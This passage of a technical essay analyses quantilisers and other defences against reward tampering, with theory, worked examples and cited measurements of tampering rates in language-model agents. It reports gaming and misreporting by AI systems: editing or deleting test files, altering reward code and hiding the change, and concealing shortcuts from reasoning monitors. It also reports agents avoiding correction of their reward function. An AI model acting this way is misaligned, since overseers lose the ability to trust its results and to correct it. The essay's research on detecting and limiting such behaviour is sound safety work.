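- The agent can receive reports about it in more than 2m states. At most m of these reports are wrong, so the majority is right.

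With one corrupt state, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each one from three places. It can then safely maximise them, and its average regret falls to zero over time. Quantilising could only limit regret to about 0.06 when 0.1% of the states were corrupt.

An example with two states shows where the extra information comes from. Each state is worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. Suppose a learner receives the same report in both states, that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. The report could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so it must be right. An ordinary learner observes each state's value only in that state. It sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and can conclude only that at least one of these values is correct.

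Some sources of feedback meet the conditions more easily than others. People can evaluate any situation while the agent is back in the laboratory, and stories can describe almost any state from almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because their choices mainly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which an agent misperceives a person's actions in one corrupt state, has no evidence from any other state, and stays there permanently.

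The conditions help with errors that depend on where the agent is, but not with errors in the source itself. If everyone the robot asks wrongly believes that showering cleans the house, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) adapted the idea for neural networks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other by its long-term consequences. It learns only from that rating.

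Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to the next rating. An agent that gets ratings for its own actions sees 10 for tampering and 1 for honest work, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, this adds an average of 5 to its ratings, whichever action it asks about. Honest work then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent still learns to prefer honest work.

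Uesato and colleagues prove this for any tampering that adds the same amount to every rating. Their policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and its average update is the same as it would be without corruption, even if the supervisor doesn't recognise the tampering.

They tested the method in a three-dimensional world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, and an agent could change the feedback by pushing or throwing a block. The table shows how often each agent tampered and its average true reward per episode. Where there are two figures, the first is for the policy-gradient algorithm and the second for Q-learning.

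| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning from the stored reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Standard, learning from a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly measures accidental disturbance. The better decoupled agent matched that figure. The penalty failed because the penalised agent learned to move the blocks in small alternating steps that the detector missed.

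Much of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. An agent that maximises only its next rating has no reason to seek chances to tamper, though it may take one it comes across. The experiment also favoured the approval agents, because their ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, and human ratings would probably be less accurate.

The proof doesn't cover actions that specifically raise their own ratings, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising. For example, a robot that persuaded its supervisor that standing in the shower was useful would raise the rating for standing in the shower but not for sweeping. They suspect that decoupling would still work if such actions were rare enough at each step, but they leave this to future work.

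### Judging futures by the current reward function

An agent can also lose its reason to tamper if it scores plans differently. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe an agent that predicts where each plan would lead and judges the result by the reward function it has now. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards that it expects to receive at each future time, including any from a reward function it has altered. If R is the reward function at the moment of choice, the new agent instead gives each plan the score

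R(first future state) + R(second future state) + …

A plan that rewrites the reward function gains nothing, because the altered function has no effect on this sum.

The post illustrates this with a grid that contains rocks, diamonds and movable words that define which objects give reward. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard agent pushes a word so that rocks give reward, then collects rocks. An agent that uses its current reward function pursues the diamonds. In the experiment, the standard agent received more reward but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

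In the 1,000-plan example, suppose the tampering plan scores 0.99 by rewriting the program that reports success. If the agent instead scores plans by applying the current program to their predicted results, the tampering plan scores 0 because the task is not done. A maximiser then picks a good plan and succeeds 90% of the time. For this to work, the agent must be able to predict the results of its plans and evaluate them with the reward function.

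The outcome differs if the plan falsifies the program's input. The current program would give a false sensor reading the same score as the future program would, so the score would stay at 0.99. The robot in the shower is an example. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss a separate remedy, applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that believes it is in the shower and the house is dirty would then earn no reward. This works only if the agent's beliefs accurately represent the state of the task and the reward function interprets them correctly.

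Designers may also want to correct the reward function later, and some agents of this type would resist. An agent that accounts for how a new function would change its later behaviour has a reason to protect the current one. In one version of the 2021 paper's grid, the initial function wrongly rewards collecting rocks, and meeting the user corrects it. Such an agent therefore avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that instead plans as if its current function will always guide its actions has no reason to avoid the user or to seek out changes, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected the function.

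This indifference also requires that the reward function score the state of the world rather than the function itself, and that it affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for example, the agent might change the function to convince them that the agent would cooperate. No version helps when the current function rewards the wrong thing, as it did in the boat race.

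Quantilising can work with only the observed reward, as long as corruption is rare enough. Everitt and colleagues recommended it in 2017 for cases where an agent can't cross-check its rewards sufficiently. They left open whether combining it with decoupled feedback that nearly meets the conditions would give a stronger guarantee. The simple bound suggests that if cross-checking exposed nine out of every ten corrupt states, reducing the corrupt share from 0.1% to 0.01%, the limit on average regret would fall from about 0.06 to 0.02.

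## One choice or many

The simplest quantiliser in Everitt and colleagues' paper draws one state and stays there, so it risks a corrupt draw only once, but a system that draws again for every task repeats the risk. With q = 0.1, a quantiliser choosing among the 1,000 plans tampers 1% of the time. Over 100 independent decisions, the probability that it tampers at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For an imitator, which tampers 0.1% of the time, the probability is 9.5%.

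If tampering has the same probability ε under γ at every decision, the probability of at least one tampering in n decisions is at most n × ε/q. To keep this bound constant, the designers must raise q in proportion to n. With ε = 0.001, keeping it at 10% over 100 decisions would require q = 1, at which point the quantiliser only imitates γ.

How much this matters depends on whether people can undo the harm. If they can repair the measurement each time, a tampering plan spoils only one task. For both systems, this harm then grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the quantiliser's expected total is at most 1/q times the imitator's. Over 100 decisions, the quantiliser would tamper once on average and complete about 89 tasks, while the imitator would complete about 36.

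Now suppose that the first tampering is permanent and no later task succeeds.

| Decisions | Imitator: any tampering | Quantiliser: any tampering | Imitator: tasks completed | Quantiliser: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 34 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% | 227 | 89 |

The quantiliser is still ahead after 100 decisions, but the imitator overtakes it after about 260. However long it runs, the quantiliser completes only about 89 tasks on average, compared with about 359 for the imitator. If permanent tampering also did damage beyond the lost tasks, the imitator would overtake sooner.

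Some harms come only from a combination of choices. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and the abstract of Taylor's paper mentions an agent that trades shares without regard for whether it crashes the market. Suppose the market crashes only if a trader places a very large order on all five days of a trading week, and human traders place such orders on 10% of days. If their choices on different days are independent, they cause a crash in one week out of 100,000. If large orders also have the highest expected profit, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh each day will place one every day and crash the market in its first week. Taylor's analysis of repeated choices assumes independent games whose hidden costs add up, whereas in this example no single order has a cost of its own.

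### Whole plans and single steps

The same thing can happen within one plan. Suppose the cleaning robot must take three steps to tamper: enter the bathroom, open the shower and turn on the water. Under γ, each step has a probability of 1 in 10, so the whole plan has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantiliser that draws complete plans with q = 0.1 tampers at most 1% of the time.

If the robot instead quantilises each step with q = 0.1, the cap on each step is 0.1/0.1 = 1. The cap on the plan is then

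0.001/0.1³ = 1,

which is no protection at all. No single step would look unusual, since a person would take it one time in ten. People rarely take all three because their choices are independent, but the robot ranks every step by the same proxy score. If all three steps rank first, the robot takes them together every time.

Quantilising each of T steps separately can make a plan up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as it is under γ. For 100 steps, each drawn from the top 1%, that factor is 10²⁰⁰. One commenter thought stepwise quantilising might be useful for tasks that γ rarely completes, since some moderation at each step might still help. The commenter conceded that the usual guarantee would no longer hold and that nobody yet understands what benefit would replace it.

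The cap on the whole plan weakens less when most of the plan's improbability comes from one step. Suppose a person would enter the bathroom to tamper only once in 1,000 times, but would then always go through with it. The cap on the first step is 0.001/0.1, or 1%, and the later steps can't raise it because they are already certain. Choosing step by step is then as safe as choosing a whole plan. Designers could try to create this situation by putting the sensor behind a cover that people almost never open.

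They could also use a larger q at each step. For three steps, keeping the top 46% each time gives the same overall cap as q = 0.1 for the whole plan, because 0.464³ is about 0.1. For 100 steps, the system could discard only the worst 2.3% of its options each time. By Taylor's optimality theorem, such a system can't have a higher expected proxy score than a quantiliser that draws whole plans under the same cap.

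Laidlaw and colleagues proved a related result about penalties for choosing actions differently from a base policy. In general, almost no such penalty can guarantee a lower limit on the change in true reward, because a small difference in one situation can make a bad situation much more likely later. This problem doesn't arise when the agent makes only one choice, as when developers treat a chatbot's whole reply as a single action, but it does when they train a model over conversations with many turns or with tools.

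### What a step's score assumes about later steps

A cap of 1 lets the robot tamper every time, but whether it does depends on how it scores the early steps. Entering the bathroom is not a success in itself, so its score depends on who the robot assumes will choose the remaining steps. If it assumes a person will, tampering follows only one time in 100 and adds little to the step's score. If it assumes it will choose them itself, aiming for the same score, the step leads to a reported success of 0.99.

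Karwowski and Douglas analyse this difference in goal-conditioned autoregressive models. These models learn how some agent behaves, then generate one step at a time, conditioning each on eventual success. Each calculation assumes that the later steps will follow the original behaviour, even though the model will condition those steps on success too. Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence. More accurate predictions don't remove it, because each calculation would still assume the original behaviour for the later steps.

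In their mountain race, the ridge path succeeds half the time if the runner chooses at random at the fork, and the forest path succeeds three-quarters of the time. The model begins with equal probabilities for the two paths, so after conditioning on success it takes the ridge with probability

0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 40%.

The ridge is in fact certain to succeed, because the model will condition on success again at the fork. But the model still takes the forest 60% of the time, so its overall success rate is 85%. A model that accounted for its own choice at the fork would compare a success probability of 1 for the ridge with 0.75 for the forest. It would take the ridge 57% of the time and succeed about 89% of the time.

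However, incoherence can limit tampering. Suppose the successful branch on the ridge leads to the timing hut, where the runner can enter a false finishing time. Reported success on that branch is still 1, but true success is 0. A runner choosing at random would tamper 25% of the time. The goal-conditioned model tampers 40% of the time, and the model that anticipates its own choice tampers 57% of the time.

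The 40% is also what conditioning the whole plan would give. There are four plans, each with a prior probability of 1/4, and their probabilities of reported success are 1, 0, 3/4 and 3/4. After conditioning, the tampering plan has a probability of 1/2.5. Karwowski and Douglas prove that the two methods always agree when the world is deterministic. Each step multiplies a plan's probability by

probability of success after the step / probability of success before it.

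On the way to the timing hut, the two factors are 0.5/0.625 and 1/0.5. The 0.5 cancels, leaving 1/0.625 = 1.6, which is the increase from 25% to 40%. If a step-by-step quantiliser uses a new cut-off at every step, its factors of 1/q don't cancel in this way, so they multiply together.

This suggests a way to quantilise one step at a time without weakening the cap. The system fixes the top fraction of complete plans at the start. It then samples each step from γ, conditional on the steps already taken and on the complete plan being in that fraction. In a deterministic world, every complete plan has the same probability as under a single draw, so the three-step tampering plan stays at 1%. The system still has to identify the complete plans in the top fraction, which is the hard part of quantilising over plans.

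Developers can reduce incoherence by retraining a model on its own goal-conditioned actions. Karwowski and Douglas prove that the model's performance never falls from one round to the next. They also prove that its performance eventually becomes optimal, provided the original behaviour gave every action some probability. In the mountain race, the model takes the ridge 40% of the time after one round of conditioning, 47% after two, 54% after three and 90% after ten. If the ridge leads to the timing hut, those are also the rates of tampering. Karwowski and Douglas checked their results only in toy environments, so it is not yet known how incoherent large trained models are.

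A step-by-step planner therefore faces a trade-off. If it assumes that γ will choose the later steps, it may pass over good plans that need consistent follow-through. If it predicts its own later choices, it can find those plans, but also tampering plans whose first steps look pointless.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes training the agent to choose each action only for its immediate reward, ignoring later rewards. The immediate reward can include approval for actions that seem good in the long term, but this approval must not depend on feedback from their results, because that could bring back the incentive to tamper.

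In the three-step example, suppose approval is unrelated to the first two tampering steps and only the third produces a high score. The robot would take each of the first two steps about one time in ten, as under γ. With q = 0.1 it would always take the third, so it would tamper about 1% of the time, as often as a quantiliser over whole plans. If the first step ranked low in approval, the robot would never begin tampering. But if the overseer mistakenly approved of entering the bathroom, tampering would become more likely.

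In Kosoy's proposal for a user's reports, the AI also plans only a short way ahead. In chess, it would repeatedly look for a short sequence of moves leading to a position that the user rates highly but would need luck to reach alone. Over a whole game, it would play much better than the user, though not as well as an AI that just tried to win. A commenter objected that repeated quantilising has much worse bounds, because the AI might steer every short sequence towards a distant goal of its own. Kosoy replied that the AI ranks each sequence only by the user's evaluation at the end of it, so it has no distant goal. The commenter accepted this but noted that the approach relies heavily on the user's evaluations.

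### Quantilal control

Kosoy has also extended quantilising to long sequences of choices without multiplying the cap at every step. The method, quantilal control, limits how much time an agent spends in each state compared with a base policy, such as a person's usual way of acting.

It applies to a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Each state s has an observed reward R(s) and an unknown penalty P(s), which is zero or more. The penalty can stand for the amount by which the observed reward exceeds the true one. Let b(s) be the share of time that the base policy spends in state s, and z(s) the share for the agent's policy. The designers assume that the average penalty under the base policy is at most k:

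sum of b(s) × P(s) over all states ≤ k.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest average of R(s) − P(s) in the worst case that this constraint allows.

As before, the adversary's best target is the state whose share of time the agent has raised the most, relative to the base policy. This gives

guaranteed value = average observed reward − k × (largest value of z(s)/b(s)).

This guarantee is the same as Taylor's, except that the largest ratio replaces 1/q. A policy has no guarantee if it visits any state that the base policy never visits.

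In the three-step example, the end of each attempt can count as a state. A person ends up tampering once in 1,000 attempts, so a robot that always tampers reaches that state 1,000 times as often. A k of only 0.001 is then enough to lower the robot's guaranteed value by 1, which cancels its entire reward, even though each step was fairly ordinary.

If an agent could divide its time among states however it liked, the best policy would be an ordinary quantiliser over states. A real agent has to pass through some states to reach others, so its best policy has no simple description as a draw from the top fraction of states.

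Liu and colleagues also compare time shares, but their penalty depends on the average of the ratio z(s)/b(s) over the agent's time instead of the ratio's largest value. Suppose an agent spends 1% of its time in a state that it visits 100 times as often as the base policy, and otherwise behaves much like the base policy. The largest ratio is 100, but the average is only about 2. Kosoy's method is therefore much stricter about brief visits to rare states, which is useful if tampering takes only a moment.

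### Simpler policies and a fast algorithm

A policy could depend on everything that has happened so far, but Kosoy proves that the agent can do equally well with a Markov policy, which depends only on the current state and the time. Any policy that uses the full history can be replaced by a Markov policy that, at each time and in each state, chooses every action as often as the old one does on average over the histories that lead there. If the old policy turns left in the kitchen after half of these histories and right after the rest, the new one turns each way half the time. Both policies then have the same probability of being in each state at the next step, and so at every later step. Since rewards and penalties depend only on the state, the guarantee is the same.

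The policy can also ignore the time if the discounting is geometric, meaning that each step counts for a fixed fraction λ of the one before. Such a policy is called stationary. The proof also averages the policy's choices over time, weighting each step by its discount, and the share of time in each state again stays the same. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, this policy may need to choose actions at random, because any fixed choice could be easier for the adversary to exploit.

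The agent doesn't have to compare every policy to find the best one. By the minimax theorem, the guaranteed value is the same if the adversary sets the penalties first and the agent then responds. Once the penalties are fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem with reward R(s) − P(s). Let V(s) be an upper limit on the value it can obtain from state s. For every state and action, V must satisfy

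V(s) ≥ (1 − λ) × (R(s) − P(s)) + λ × (average V of the next state).

Together with the limits on P, these conditions form a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Solving it gives the penalties that make the agent's value at the start as low as possible. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the number of states and actions. For the 25-tile grid of Everitt and colleagues, the program has 50 unknowns and 151 inequalities, far fewer than the number of policies their general quantiliser would have to evaluate.

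The program gives the guaranteed value. To find a policy that achieves it, Kosoy's algorithm sets a minimum probability for one action in one state, solves the program again and checks whether the value has fallen. It uses a binary search to find how high that minimum can go without lowering the value, then moves on to the next action. Kosoy concludes that quantilising is "not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization", at least when the agent already knows how its actions affect the world and how the base policy behaves.

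### When one corruption affects every later reward

Quantilal control assumes that the penalty depends only on the current state and that penalties add up over time. Tampering may not fit the first assumption. Suppose the robot rewires its sensor and then returns to a dirty kitchen, where the sensor now reports a perfect score. The kitchen's penalty depends on what the robot did earlier, so no single penalty P(s) for the kitchen is correct.

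The designers can restore the assumption by including the sensor's condition in the state. "In the kitchen with a working sensor" and "in the kitchen with a rewired sensor" then become two states with different penalties. This requires the designers to know which parts of the measurement could be corrupted, and the robot to be able to detect the sensor's condition. Kosoy left partially observable environments to future work.

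Permanent tampering can also make a robot's guarantee very poor. Suppose a person following the base policy would rewire the sensor once in a million steps, and nobody would ever repair it. If λ = 0.999, so that roughly the next 1,000 steps matter, the base policy spends about 0.1% of its discounted time with a rewired sensor. A robot that rewired it at once would multiply that share by about 1,000.

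If the next ten million steps matter, the base policy spends about 91% of its discounted time with a rewired sensor. Rewiring the sensor immediately raises that share by a factor of only 1.1. The average penalty under the base policy is then so high that no policy has a useful guarantee, not even imitation. If the base policy included repairs that took 1,000 steps on average, its share of time with a rewired sensor would stay near 0.1% however far ahead the designers looked. A robot that prevented those repairs would then greatly increase its share, which would weaken its guarantee.

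## How common tampering is in the base distribution

Rewired sensors stay rare if people seldom rewire them and soon repair them, but designers who rely on this need to know how rare they are. Every guarantee that uses ε/q, the cap on a quantiliser's probability of tampering, likewise requires knowing the base tampering rate ε. If ε is ten times the designers' estimate, the cap is ten times what they think.

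The rate of tampering depends on where the base distribution comes from. Designers could base it on records of what people did, a model that predicts what people would do, or a model already trained by reinforcement learning.

### Recorded human actions

If a system draws directly from a collection of recorded plans, ε is the share of those plans that involve tampering, and people can in principle inspect every one. Tampering will be rare if the people in the records couldn't access the measurement, expected to be caught, or cared about the task itself. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Anthropic, 2024) compares reward tampering to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to their salary, which is rare because few employees could do it and even fewer would try.

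Tampering is probably more common when people report their own results and their pay depends on them. Cleaners who fill in their own inspection sheets may tick off rooms they never entered. Checking the sheets might not reveal this, because a false sheet looks like an honest one.

The records also reflect what was easy for a person. A person might need a ladder and a screwdriver to alter a sensor, while a robot with access to the sensor's software might need a single command. Records of people cleaning by hand contain no information about how often people would use that command. Designers could instead record people using the robot's controls to clean.

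Finally, a new task needs plans that nobody has recorded. Designers will usually have to train a model to supply them.

### Jermyn's argument about generative models

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn argues that the natural way to build a quantiliser is to sample from a generative model, which learns to produce text or actions like those in its training data. Developers would train a language model on human writing, then prompt it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task and is about to explain how. Tampering should be rare in the model's outputs if good people rarely tamper. But the model might write as someone who wrongly believes they are good, since such a person fits the prompt equally well.

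Such a model plans about as well as a random good person. Developers could ask for an "extremely capable" person instead, but Jermyn warns that this also raises the odds of a bad outcome. Suppose that 0.1% of the model's plans imitate a deceptive AI that always tampers, and the rest imitate people who tamper once in 10,000 times. The base tampering rate is about 0.11%. If half of the deceptive plans but 1% of the human ones fit the description "extremely capable", adding that description to the prompt raises the rate to about 4.8%. With q = 0.1, the upper bound on the quantiliser's chance of tampering rises from 1.1% to 48%.

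The cap of 1/q limits the extra risk from a smaller q, but not from a change of prompt, which alters γ itself. A prompt also selects among texts, so if it occurs in one human document in a million, the text that follows it can be up to a million times as likely as in human writing as a whole. Designers therefore have to measure ε with the prompt in place.

Jermyn concludes that a quantiliser is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. It is reasonable to say that danger rises with power, but the added power can still be worth the added danger. In the 1,000-plan example, quantilising with q = 0.1 more than doubles true success, and the system still tampers only 1% of the time.

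One commenter expected this trade-off to matter less than training data that was unsafe from the start. Another suggested training the model on its own outputs, so that its standard for a fairly good biologist gradually rises. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but thought a gradual path could plausibly end in a dangerous model too.

### Small errors in imitation

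Even a model that predicts people very well may produce tampering plans much more often than they do. Generative models usually learn by raising the probability they assign to the recorded data. Suppose a model moves 1% of its probability from human plans to tampering plans that no person would produce. Each human plan then becomes 1% less likely, which worsens the model's training score by only about 0.015 bits per plan, even if the plan is thousands of words long.

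Training therefore does little to correct the model's error. If people tampered once in a million times, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that used their actual behaviour as its base distribution would tamper at most once in 100,000 times. With the model as its base distribution, the same quantiliser could tamper 10% of the time. Human writing may make such errors more likely, since novels, news reports and research papers describe a lot of cheating that their readers would never attempt.

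### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so tampering that earns rewards during training can become common very quickly. Africa and Ting trained their self-grading models for only 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples of each task. By then, the models' grades on summaries were far above their accuracy. The gap was much smaller, about 0.20, for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the right answer is clearer. Africa and Ting suggest that inflating a grade is more attractive when honest success is uncertain.

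Training can also entrench a bad habit that a model already had. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested models on text versions of grid-based games and found that they settled on strategies with a high observed reward before they had ever tried the safe one. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, had the same problem, and encouraging them to explore did not solve it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. On the same multi-step computing tasks, V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. These figures include reading leaked answers and forging intermediate results as well as tampering. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of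 failures in evaluation, calls the comparison only suggestive.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high rate of exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained partly with reinforcement learning, and Thaman found no exploits by either on the standard tasks. On harder versions, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, though the rate rose for all 13 models in the study. The harder versions offered the same exploits, but an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. This fits the ten-choice case, in which tampering had an advantage because the honest route was long.

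A developer's next model may tamper at a quite different rate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that confirmed cheating on five sets of agent tasks generally increased from one release to the next, until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. Designers who replace the model behind γ therefore need to measure ε again.

### Estimating ε from samples

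Suppose the designers draw N plans independently from γ, inspect them all and find no tampering. If the true rate is ε, the probability of this clean result is (1 − ε)ᴺ, or about e^(−εN). It falls to 5% when εN is about 3, so

95% upper limit on ε ≈ 3/N.

To hold tampering to 1% with q = 0.1, the designers need ε to be at most 0.001, and showing this takes about 3,000 samples with no tampering. In general, they need about 3/(q × the tampering rate they will accept) samples. For a 1% rate, that is 30,000 samples with q = 0.01 and 300 million with q = one in a million. If one of the samples is a tampering plan, the upper limit on ε rises to about 4.7/N, so with q = 0.1 the designers need about 4,700 samples instead of 3,000.

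Smaller samples can be falsely reassuring. In the 1,000-plan example, there is a 74% chance that 300 draws will not include the tampering plan. Even if none of Carey's 380 Video Pinball recordings had contained tampering, the upper limit on ε would be about 0.8%, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could still tamper 8% of the time.

The designers can reduce the work by inspecting only plans that the quantiliser might choose. They could draw 3,000 plans, rank them and inspect the top 300. If none of these tampers, the upper limit on tampering within the top tenth is 3/300, or 1%, which is the figure they wanted. This limit applies only to the ranking they tested, because a new proxy score could move uninspected tampering plans into the top tenth.

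The samples must also be independent. Suppose the designers draw 100 plans for each of 30 tasks, and whether a model tampers depends almost entirely on the task. The 3,000 plans then provide little more information than 30 independent samples, so the upper limit is nearly 10% instead of 0.1%.

### Tampering that the detector misses

The 3/N rule assumes that the detector catches every case of tampering. If it catches only a fraction d of cases, the upper limit becomes 3/(N × d). A detector that misses half of all tampering doubles the limit, so with 3,000 clean samples, ε could be as high as 0.2% and, with q = 0.1, the quantiliser could tamper up to 2% of the time. The designers would need 6,000 clean samples to bring that back down to 1%.

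If the detector misses some kind of tampering entirely, no number of samples will bound how common it is. This is a serious problem because a plan that gets past the detector may well get an inflated proxy score too. The missed cases would then be concentrated at the top of the ranking, where the quantiliser draws its plans.

The designers can estimate d by testing the detector on known cases, but this also takes a large sample. Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic detector had passed as honest and found no exploits. By the same calculation, up to about 6% of such runs could still contain one.

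Many detectors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale. One model, for example, reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster. A detector that relied on a stated rationale would miss the other 28%. Similarly, *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that models that misrepresented their work often wrote nothing in their reasoning about planning to do so.

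Training can also change how much a detector misses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how, in one training run of a Google model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more of Google's findings, from a small run that was not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

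If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the model mentioned fell by about 10%. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking. These figures don't estimate ε, because a shortcut is not necessarily tampering. But a tampering detector that relied on written reasoning could fail in the same way.

### When deployment differs from the test

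A test that finds no tampering limits ε only under the conditions of the test. If 3,000 samples contain no tampering, ε could still be as high as 0.1% in the test. If tampering is ten times as common in deployment, ε could be 1% there, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could tamper 10% of the time.

A few unusual tasks can make this difference. Suppose 5% of the tasks in deployment give the system access to its own measurement, and the base model tampers in a tenth of them. The overall rate is then 0.5%, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could tamper in up to 5% of tasks. If the test included no such tasks, it would find no tampering however many samples the designers drew.

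*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly conditions can affect cheating, a related behaviour. It gave nine current agents tasks that called for honest work and planted clues to an easier way, such as a file containing the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating score, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. Most of this cheating was not tampering, because an agent that copies an answer does not alter the measurement.

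Phan and colleagues also ran six models in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. The average cheating rate of one model, Muse Spark 1.3, rose from 41.6% in its developer's harness to 96.6% in a general one. On creative writing, it rose from 0% to 100%. If tampering varied as much, finding none in one harness would provide no assurance about another. Changing one sentence of the prompt also sharply reduced cheating in a chess task.

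Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that they are getting better at this, and describes tests set in real research code that closely resemble how a company uses its models. In *CheatBench*, however, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat less often.

### Measured rates of tampering

A 2024 study by Anthropic is one of the few to count actual tampering over many trials. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. Early tasks let it flatter a user's political views, and later ones let it alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to a copy of its own reward code, which they had never done in training. It tampered with the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried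 to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

Training the model not to flatter users greatly reduced tampering but didn't eliminate it, and training it to be harmless made no significant difference. The researchers had made tampering easier to consider by telling the model it was in training and giving it a private space to plan in. According to a later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the main uncertainty is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

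*EvilGenie* (2025) measured tampering by giving three commercial coding agents 145 clearly stated programming problems, along with the file that tested their solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test file in 3.4% of cases and modified it in 0.7%. The other two agents did neither.

The table applies these results to a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that uses each model as its base distribution. The upper limits assume that the detector missed nothing and that deployment resembles the test.

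| Base model | Result | 95% upper limit on ε | Cap on tampering at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model (Anthropic) | 0 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| Model after the series of tasks (Anthropic) | 45 in 32,768 | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, standard tasks (Thaman) | No exploits of any kind | 1.3% | 13% |
| Each of the two agents that left the test file alone (*EvilGenie*) | 0 in 145 | 2.0% | 20% |
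| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deletions only (*EvilGenie*) | 5 in 145 | about 7% | about 70% |

The studies offered different opportunities to tamper and used very different numbers of trials, so the rows are not a ranking of the models. Even if a model never tampered in 145 problems, a quantiliser based on it could still tamper up to one time in five. The helpful-only model has by far the lowest limit, but that limit applies only to the one kind of opportunity the researchers tested.

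For some models, even the lowest plausible rate of tampering would be too high. OpenAI's o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of cases on Thaman's benchmark, and tampering was the most common of the six categories of exploit. It must therefore have made up at least a sixth of the total, so o3 tampered in at least about 2% of cases. A quantiliser based on o3 with q = 0.1 could then tamper 20% of the time or more.

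The newest results for current models, such as those from *CheatBench*, mostly concern other kinds of cheating. They can't replace a direct measurement of ε, because a model that often copies answers may rarely tamper with its reward, and vice versa.

Designers can also lower ε by changing the environment instead of the model. Thaman protected the files used for evaluation, restricted access to other files and checked each step more strictly. The average exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If all the exploits were tampering, the cap at q = 0.1 would fall from 65% to 8%.

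## Whether practical approximations keep the guarantee

Even when designers know ε, the ε/q bound applies to a system that samples exactly from the top fraction of γ. No system can rank every text a language model might write, so a practical quantiliser must work from samples. The most direct method is to draw N plans independently from the base model, rank them by proxy score and pick one at random from the top fraction q of the list. A plan can be any complete output, such as a reply or a program.

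This method keeps the cap exactly, even when N is small. Let m = qN be the number of plans in the top fraction of the list. Each of the N draws produces a given plan a with probability γ(a). The system then picks that draw with probability 1/m if it ranks in the top m, and with probability 0 if it doesn't. Adding up over the N draws gives

probability of choosing a ≤ N × γ(a) × 1/m = γ(a)/q.

Sampling reduces performance somewhat. In the 1,000-plan example, a list of 100 draws contains an average of ten plans from the top tenth, but often fewer, and ordinary plans then fill the remaining places. The table compares four rules with the same tenfold cap.

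| Rule | Probability of tampering | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 draws | 1.0% | 0.68 |
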